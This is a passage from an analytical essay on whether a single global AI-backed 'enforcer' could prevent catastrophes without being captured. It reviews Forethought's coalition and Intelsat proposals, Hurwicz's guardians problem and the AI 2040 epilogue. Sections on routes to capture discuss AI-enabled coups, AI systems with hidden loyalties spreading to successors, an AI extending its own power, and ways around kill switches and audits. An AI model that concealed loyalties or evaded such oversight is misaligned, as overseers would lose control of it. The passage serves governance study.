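Bostrom points out that competition, foreign intervention, emigration and the example of better-run societies all limit the damage a bad state can do, and that inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it. An enforcer would largely escape these checks, even if it left national governments alone. If its inspectors started taking bribes, no rival inspectorate could win over its customers, no army could depose it, and anyone who moved from Brazil to Norway would find the same inspectors there. The legal scholar Ilya Somin likewise argues in the Cato Institute's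 *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that the subjects of a world government cannot "vote with their feet".

Pointing to examples elsewhere would also work less well. Brazilians can compare their schools with Norway's, but nobody could compare the enforcer with a second one to see whether a safe world needs so much surveillance. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. That would let people keep comparing governments, but there would still be only one enforcer.

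The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a tyranny would last much longer if no countries remained outside it. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and that the important question is whether this was inherent or accidental. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) explains why they ended mostly by succession. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threats while they lived, but later leaders did not want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then stagnate until its neighbours could overwhelm it.

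A world state would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesswork.

A minimal singleton would leave the world divided into separate countries, so part of Caplan's mechanism would still apply. The enforcer's officials could still see free and prosperous societies and lose faith in a repressive chief. An AI enforcer might not have this weakness. Caplan worries that life extension would let a dictator avoid the problem of succession, and an AI that copies its goals exactly would avoid it too.

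Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied in 2008 that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it later went bad, there would be no free countries left as a safety valve. He also thought it highly implausible that one country could monopolise a breakthrough in AI long enough to subjugate the rest. This second claim is now more doubtful than the first.

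### Routes to capture

Someone could capture an enforcer by controlling it from the start, perhaps before anyone has written its mandate. Forethought's tentative note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) argues that this could happen without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the rules. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then be a de facto world government and would hand power back only if it chose to.

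How likely this is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the growth in AI capabilities is, which Forethought does not claim to know. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, since the company's own government could take it over. Rivals could threaten a single government with war, or cut off its supply of chip-making equipment, until it shared its AI. A coalition that already included the chip-making countries would be harder to pressure. The main problem for a minimal singleton is that the board would have the capacity to rule the world before it wrote its own mandate, if it wrote one at all.

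Even if an enforcer is properly founded, its own leaders could still seize control of it. Leaders who are already in charge only have to deter potential opponents from resisting, which is easier if each step is ambiguous. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts this with what people imagine, which is tanks in the streets and generals refusing an illegal order. The head of a world enforcer could describe almost any step as catching plotters, and could keep the evidence secret.

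Corrupt staff are a different danger, because they can put the enforcer at risk without gaining any control themselves. If an inspector takes a bribe to ignore a hidden data centre, and that data centre produces a superintelligence, the people who paid the bribe may be able to overthrow the enforcer.

Controlling the enforcer's AI may be the quickest way to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI that can replace soldiers and officials removes this obstacle. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Hidden loyalties could spread if AI systems help design their successors.

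The risk that someone seizes control of an AI enforcer is separate from the risk that the AI extends its power of its own accord. Solving the second problem could make the first worse, because an AI that obeys more reliably is more useful to a usurper.

### Who guards the guardians

Letting someone remove the enforcer, an obvious safeguard, conflicts with the definition of a singleton, which must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal ones. If a council can dismiss the enforcer and enforce that decision, the council is the real sovereign and the enforcer works for it. Otherwise the enforcer can ignore the council, and nobody holds it to account. Adding another body to supervise the council raises the same problem for that body.

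The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. Plato was more optimistic, and one of his characters calls it absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

Hurwicz separates the legal game, in which people make only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which includes everything they can actually do. Rules can fail even when nobody can gain by switching to another permitted move, because somebody may still gain by cheating. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. A constitution for a world enforcer describes the legal game. If it says that the enforcer must step down after losing a vote, that rule works only if the consequences of refusing make stepping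 down more attractive.

Hurwicz thinks the regress can end in several ways. Some penalties need no guard, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, are honest and have enough standing to keep others honest. Voters can dismiss the supervisors who are supposed to watch the police. Ambition can also help. In one agency, staff shared their bribes with supervisors, who passed on part of what they received. Higher judicial officials advanced their careers by breaking this up with a sting operation.

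Voters are probably the best check on an ordinary government, but they may not be much use against a single enforcer. They can dismiss a minister because police and soldiers will obey the next one, whereas an enforcer with automated weapons would not need anyone's obedience. Somin also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about national ones. The sting worked because the officials behind it had the power to arrest the culprits, and nobody would have that power over a supreme enforcer.

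### Dividing the enforcer

Hurwicz's most promising idea is a circle of three guards. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle needs no fourth guard, but Hurwicz assumes that being watched makes people honest. The guards could instead agree to split the treasure, and they would have a strong incentive to do so if the treasure were control of the world.

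The risk of collusion depends on whether the guards fail independently. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum version of Forethought's note, puts the chance that any given democratic leader has authoritarian impulses at 20%. If four leaders would have to cooperate to make a coalition autocratic, and their impulses are independent, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if there is a 5% chance of a shared shock that turns all four towards autocracy at once, such as a war scare or a hidden fault in an AI they all use, the risk is at least 5%, roughly 30 times higher. One reader of the note therefore wanted a system that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially correlated ones.

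Giving several enforcers vetoes over one another makes both abuse and enforcement harder. Suppose there are three enforcers, and each independently has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking action against a real breach. If all three must agree, the chance of abuse is 0.1%, but they act on just 73% of real breaches. If any two can authorize action, they act on 97%, but the chance of abuse rises to 2.8%. Neither rule is good enough when a single missed plague could kill billions. Vetoes therefore suit slow, important decisions, such as adding a prohibition or attacking a state, much better than routine interceptions.

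Another option is to give one body the sensors and another the weapons, so that neither can do much alone. The armed body would still be stronger, because it could seize the other's files by force. Weapons that need new codes from the other body every day could partly correct this. Like the tyre-slashing device, this safeguard would not depend on anyone's honesty, but for as long as the arrangement lasted it would have to withstand attempts by the armed body's engineers to bypass it.

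Public audits would help more against bribery and gradual abuse than against a sudden seizure of power. The enforcer could publish, after a delay, how many people it had searched, why, and what it had found. Teams from rival countries could test its AI for hidden loyalties, since each would be keen to catch another country's backdoor. But publishing all the enforcer's methods would help plotters evade them, and audits would be useful only if someone had the power to act on a damning report.

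Fixed terms for officials limit how long any one person has to build up power, but they don't limit an AI that stays in place while the officials change. The enforcer's authority would therefore need an end date too.

### Forethought's coalition

*AGI and World Government* recommends that a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project, with fixed and weighted votes, under an explicitly interim arrangement. It argues only that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that government control might even concentrate power, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

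A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries that accept the limits on training, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to new members.

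Forethought prefers democracies partly because it doubts that the United States would accept anything broader. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This is a strange measure of representation because it makes leaving out most of humanity look like a small loss. The argument that several governments can restrain one another is better, but it conflicts with the proposed vote shares. With 52%, the United States could take most decisions alone, so often only one leader would have to go bad, not four.

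Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share counted, the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders, since the founders hold 67% including the US share. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the count ignored their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions by itself. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent this, but its draft treaty omits that condition.

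The physical safeguards may be stronger than the votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to decrypt it. These measures would make it much harder to seize the AI early on. They would be less useful once the AI was running, because a model has to be decrypted to run, and someone with access might copy it. They would be useless against a government whose AI had already built it an army.

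Fixing the votes prevents a country from gaining power by increasing its population, which might become easy if software minds counted as citizens. Weighting them prevents small countries from being heavily overrepresented. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But fixed weights go out of date as populations change. If one country's population grew by 3% a year for a century while another's stayed level, the first country's voting power per person would fall to about a nineteenth of what it was, while the second's would stay the same. Forethought recognises this tension, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary.

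### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. The most important decisions needed 12.5% on top of the American share, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which equalled the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

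The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company. The United States, the dominant country, therefore gave up control roughly as it had promised.

The United States had reasons to do this that might not apply to AGI. It expected its technological lead to shrink anyway, and it mainly wanted a quick start and control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Satellites also gave it no means of overpowering the other members. Forethought accepts that if American dominance in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to make the same trade.

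The proposed deadline is also too late. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the scenario that worries Forethought, superintelligence arrives soon after AGI, so the board might be unstoppable by the time the deadline arrived. Settling the permanent terms before AGI would be safer. The draft also has no provision for a missed deadline. If the project's decryption keys expired automatically, delay would hurt the people in control instead of helping them.

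### The objection from those left out

The nine suggested founders together have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. The other 91% could reply that they have no reason to obey an arrangement just because the United States will accept it.

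Countries outside the project would have to give up training frontier AI or lose all trade related to AI. Those that gave it up would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

The reserved equity would not give outsiders much influence either. Half would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to their populations. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%, though it has nearly 18% of the world's people. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board.

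The Intelsat talks left out developing countries too, partly because the United States expected them to want one vote per country. But satellites needed ground stations, so countries that disliked the terms could refuse to build them, and the Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971. A world enforcer would forbid rivals, so people who objected to its founding terms would have no comparable way to opt out. Forethought warns that countries facing this prospect might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project.

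Forethought proposes offering outsiders benefits and credible reassurance but little formal power, at least if they are authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That is some reason not to let every government run the AI, but a much weaker reason to deny outsiders a vote on new prohibitions or on extending the interim period, since that vote would let them restrain the project without directing it.

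### The risk of capture over time

None of these safeguards is certain to work, and the remaining risk accumulates over time. An enforcer with a 0.5% chance of irreversible capture each year would have about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of avoiding capture for 200 years, the period Goertzel proposed for the AI Nanny.

| Yearly chance of capture | No capture in 20 years | In 50 years | In 200 years | In 1,000 years |
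|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Nobody knows the true rate. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding at "far less than 50%", which is a guess. A 50% chance over 200 years would be about 0.35% a year, so the guess implies a lower rate. Caplan's 25% is about 0.03% a year if the single government exists for the whole 1,000 years. But both figures are for totalitarianism, and a less extreme group could also capture an enforcer.

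If the yearly risk of capture stays constant, however small, a permanent enforcer will almost certainly be captured eventually. It has good long-term odds only if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk started at 0.5% a year and halved every 20 years, the enforcer would have about an 86% chance of never being captured. The risk might shrink if the founding were the most dangerous time and safeguards improved with practice. But it could also grow as the enforcer's technology improved and the people who remembered the reasons for its limits died.

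A temporary enforcer is much more likely to avoid capture, provided it really ends. Replacing it with a successor creates a new opportunity for capture. Suppose that dividing 200 years into ten terms cut the yearly risk of capture to 0.1%, but each of the nine handovers had a 2% chance of going irreversibly wrong. The chance of avoiding capture would be 0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.98⁹, or about 68%, well above 37%. If each handover had an 8.5% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the advantage would disappear.

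Appointing an enforcer for a limited term makes sense if the danger is temporary, but if the danger never passes, there will be a good argument for renewing the term each time it ends.

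## What a minimal enforcer leaves open and what it lets happen

Even an enforcer that nobody captures and that never exceeds its mandate would affect how people live under it. One argument for a narrow mandate is that it keeps the future open, because the enforcer prevents a few disasters and people decide everything else. But "open" can mean at least three things:

- Diversity: many ways of life exist side by side.
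- Revisability: later generations can still change course.
- Neutrality: the enforcer takes no side on values.

Suppose an enforcer bans only unsafe AI and weapons of mass destruction in a world of 200 countries. Every government might then use AI to police its citizens and to raise children who never question the official creed. The world would have 200 creeds, but no later generation could change any of them. Or one attractive culture might spread everywhere through films, trade and migration, until only one way of life is left, even though people can still change their minds. The enforcer would have stayed neutral in both cases. It could try to prevent these outcomes by requiring free elections and subsidies for minority cultures, but then it would no longer be neutral.

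*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts such futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. Strong cultures behind closed borders produce local lock-ins that nobody can escape, while weak cultures with open borders let a single culture take over. Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with fairly open borders, but a purely preventive enforcer would do nothing to bring that about.

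Prohibitions with neutral aims can also have unequal effects. For example, a ban on conquest applies equally to every country but favours those that already hold territory when it begins. Some prohibitions directly limit what later generations can choose. Tegmark's Gatekeeper would block superintelligence forever, even if everyone alive in 2300 wanted it.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* argues that a minimal state is legitimate. The last part argues that it is also inspiring, because it gives people room to pursue very different ideals.

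Nozick asks readers to imagine creating any world they like, with any inhabitants. The inhabitants can do the same, and can leave for a world of their own. Someone who creates a world to rule as a tyrant will soon be alone there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine a better one that would also keep its members. Worlds would compete for people with something to offer, so nobody could exploit those people for long.

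The closest real equivalent is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities. Ramsahoye quotes Nozick's conclusion that "utopia will consist of utopias, of many different and divergent communities". A community could abolish private property or ban certain books, as long as its members had chosen to live there. Its members could try to persuade outsiders to copy them, but could not force them. Nozick's central authority would stop communities from invading one another and enforce the right to leave, so it is close to a minimal enforcer with the right to leave as one extra rule.

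In the thought experiment, people can leave a community without loss or difficulty, and everyone can picture the alternatives. Neither is true of real communities, so much depends on what the right to leave includes.

### What it takes to make exit real

The simplest right of exit is a ban on using force to stop an adult from leaving. It would help many people, but not those who have never heard of anywhere better. Ramsahoye expects that AI could let a state screen every piece of incoming information. The enforcer would then have to keep an uncensored channel open against the state's wishes.

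People who want to leave also need transport and somewhere to go. An enforcer could easily pay for a plane ticket, but a trip to the nearest star would take more than 40 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Nozick lets communities turn newcomers away, and if they all did, the right to leave would be worthless. Somebody would have to either make a community accept refugees or set aside a place for them. Nozick also mentions people who want to leave after their community has paid for their education. If a community can demand repayment first, it can trap its members with debt, so the enforcer would have to decide what they owe.

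Children are a harder case. Nozick thinks they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but recognises that their parents may badly want to prevent this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not asked all the children what they wanted, even though leaving school early might keep them from ever joining the wider world. An enforcer that guaranteed exit for children would have to take a position on whether parents can make this choice for them.

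Digital minds, if they exist, could travel as data at the speed of light. But whoever owns the hardware could pause, edit or delete them, or keep a copy of one that leaves. To protect every copy, the enforcer would need to monitor computers about as closely as Yudkowsky's Sysop would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing institutions for the rights of digital beings before an intelligence explosion makes them urgent.

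Even a complete guarantee of exit might not be enough to protect people. Ramsahoye suggests that states could eventually design their members' values so that nobody wants to leave.

### How *AI 2040* divides space

*AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, has an epilogue about what happens after superintelligence. Alexander explains that its creators left this out of the main text because they worried that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

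By about 2040 in the scenario, people trust AI systems enough to give them the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This arrangement looks a lot like a minimal enforcer. As Alexander describes it, the AI would protect China's paramount leader from a coup just as it would protect an elected American president.

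People then receive claims to resources in space, which they can trade for assets on Earth. They can do largely what they like with their share, but universal rights forbid slavery and torture. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, reports that the epilogue also describes giving 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The scenario's space governance supplement considers handing out resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. If the dates kept growing tenfold, it would take 100,000 years to hand out half of the resources.

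The supplement suggests putting a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence) on every probe that leaves to colonise another star, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a full proposal. If someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, so enforcement has to be local and prevent breaches instead of punishing them. Each nightwatchman would therefore keep a decisive strategic advantage over its colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would protect property and stop anyone from destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves, though the nightwatchman might also collect taxes, which would make it more than minimal.

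Forethought accepts that this would be a lock-in event. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony. Using several designs avoids that but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. For example, if each of ten designs had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 10%. Several designs therefore protect better against tyranny, since most colonies would escape it, but worse against a physics disaster that spreads from one colony to all the others.

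The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others, but victims of torture would then lose their protection. Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

### The dispute over the epilogue

Some objections are about whether anyone can define the forbidden acts. The supplement acknowledges that the exact limits of slavery and torture are hard to specify, and suggests that superintelligence could help. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked why people wouldn't then have it solve the rest of moral philosophy before dividing the universe. One of the scenario's creators replied that this was basically the right way to use AI, and that the epilogue was meant to show concretely what the answers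 might look like. But he conceded that AI might not become good enough at philosophy by default.

Courts already enforce bans on torture without a complete theory of suffering, so borderline cases don't rule out such a ban. But existing definitions would fit poorly. The 1984 United Nations convention covers severe pain inflicted intentionally with the involvement or consent of a public official, so it might not cover a private owner who torments software minds in a distant galaxy. The enforcer would also have to decide which software can suffer.

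A rule against brainwashing would be even harder to write. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, says that the scenario's limit on persuasive AI has no concrete standard yet. Nobody has said exactly how helping someone learn differs from convincing them that you are right.

People might use AI to keep their own beliefs from changing. Wei Dai, a participant in the discussion, expected that some religious believers would tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their own loyalty. A defender of the epilogue thought few settlers would do this, and doubted that any dogma would last unchanged for more than a couple of thousand years.

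History supports the defender only if AI does not change how beliefs pass from one generation to the next. A community with a 1% chance of abandoning its creed in each generation has an even chance of having done so after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. If AI tutors cut the chance per generation to one in a million, reaching even odds would take about 17 million years. The defender suggested a global rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. That seems sensible, but enforcing it would mean examining how people came to believe what they do.

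The defender argued more broadly that the obvious alternative to live-and-let-live is an all-out contest over values, and that religious toleration has worked better than religious war. A critic answered that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan was terrible for the country's women, and preferred to let an aligned superintelligence decide. Others favored some version of Yudkowsky's idea of working out what people would want if they knew more.

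Afghanistan is a mixed example, since 20 years of war did not keep the Taliban from returning. The history of toleration is not entirely reassuring either. European rulers accepted toleration after the Thirty Years' War partly because neither side could win. A supreme enforcer could impose its values with little harm to itself, so it would not be driven to tolerance by exhaustion. The remaining reason for restraint is that its values might be wrong, which is a very good reason if nobody can undo the result.

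### Protected tyrannies

In January 1979 the Vietnamese army overthrew the Khmer Rouge, under whom at least 1.5 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people had died. Three months later Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda. An enforcer with a simple ban on conquest would have stopped both armies. If it also ignored what governments did to their own people, it would protect tyrannies from foreign armies that might overthrow them. But if it allowed exceptions to the ban, or banned atrocities as well, it would have to judge how governments treat their citizens, which would expand its mandate and require it to take a moral side.

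One argument against having the enforcer police abuse is that an authority that can enter any prison or school is more dangerous, if someone captures it, than one that only inspects data centres. Its rules could also expand, for example from torture to harsh prison conditions and then to poverty. Repressive governments might refuse to join, and if the agreement collapsed, everyone would again be exposed to the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. Outsiders would still have peaceful ways to help, such as asylum, broadcasts and boycotts. Rescue is also a common excuse for invasion but seldom the main motive. Even Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings, was largely a response to attacks across its border.

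The case for adding rules is that an enforcer interferes when it turns back an army coming to rescue people from a tyranny. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, it then owes the victims some protection in return. Tyrannies might also last much longer than they used to, because AI police would not mutiny and no foreign army could invade.

Forethought also argues from scale. It expects billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems, or at least 10¹⁵ in all. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of becoming a place of mass torture, about 1,000 would. But Forethought also assumes that defence may be much easier than attack in space, so outsiders might be unable to rescue the victims even without an enforcer. In that case, the argument for a rule against torture in space depends on how bad the suffering would be, while on Earth it also depends on the enforcer having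 blocked the rescuers.

A narrow rule against mass killing would be the easiest to defend, because large numbers of deaths are much easier to detect than brainwashing and most governments have already joined the Genocide Convention of 1948. Such a rule would have covered the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia. It would not help people whose rulers keep them alive but enslaved, so there is a good case for also banning slavery and the use of force to stop people from leaving. Each added ban would give the enforcer more to inspect. Founders could let an outside body, not the enforcer, decide when a government had broken the rules, but that body might be deadlocked when it was most needed.

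### Competition and inequality

A purely preventive enforcer would not interfere with economic competition. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). In Plan A, governments confine AI-assisted growth to monitored zones. A minimal enforcer could not do this unless the leading country was becoming a rival to the enforcer itself. The leader could therefore buy up other countries' land, companies and media without breaking any rule, leaving those countries formally independent but with much less control over how they lived.

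Peace might also give rulers less reason to share wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that democracies redistribute partly because national power depends on a strong economy, which benefits from an educated and fairly independent workforce. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. An enforcer that prevents war would weaken it further, since a government safe from invasion needs less power.

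*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* argues that inequality could become permanent if people can sell their claims to space. It compares the plan to post-Soviet privatisation, in which ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control. The essay argues that this inequality would matter for lifespans rather than luxuries, because someone with 1,000 galaxies would have enough energy to live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

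Whether there is enough money on Earth to buy most people's claims to galaxies, which a reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted, depends on the price. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach and the world's assets are worth $500 trillion. Buying 90% of the galaxies would cost $18 trillion at $1,000 each, less than 4% of those assets, and $450 trillion at $25,000 each, or 90%. People who need money badly will accept the lower price. Few would need to in Plan A, because everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, but a minimal enforcer would pay no dividend.

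The essay proposes making the claims unsellable, or giving away only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and holding a new competition or civic process for each later shell of space. One reader pointed out that people could clone themselves to win more in later rounds. The author replied that clones could count as one person, but then somebody has to decide who is a clone.

Another essay, *On owning galaxies*, casts doubt on whether property rights would survive superintelligence. A supreme enforcer could preserve them if, like Forethought's nightwatchmen, it had a mandate to protect property, but it would then also protect whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying space settlement and restricting early grabs for resources, which seem to fit a minimal mandate better.

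### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill wants society to do more than avoid catastrophe. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* presents his concept of viatopia, a transitional society that is well placed to reach an almost ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance on which problems to choose.

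A viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which MacAskill sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome 1. If an enforcer gave humanity a 99% chance of survival but left it in a world worth 0.2 on average, the expected value would be about 0.2. That society would be very safe but not a viatopia. A society with only a 70% chance of survival, but an average value of 0.75 if it survived, would just qualify, with an expected value of 0.525.

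MacAskill provisionally lists things that would benefit a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help it steer, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time. Of all these, a minimal enforcer would directly provide only low catastrophic risk and the prevention of some wars. Other institutions could provide the rest, but the enforcer would have no mandate to make them do so, or to stop a government from banning debate.

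Viatopia would also make some choices hard to reverse, because MacAskill wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. One reader of the essay wondered whether a society should remain a viatopia forever and never settle on a final answer. MacAskill does not assume that the period of reflection must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. If an enforcer banned superintelligence, people would have to live under that enforcer for as long as they needed to work out their values by themselves.
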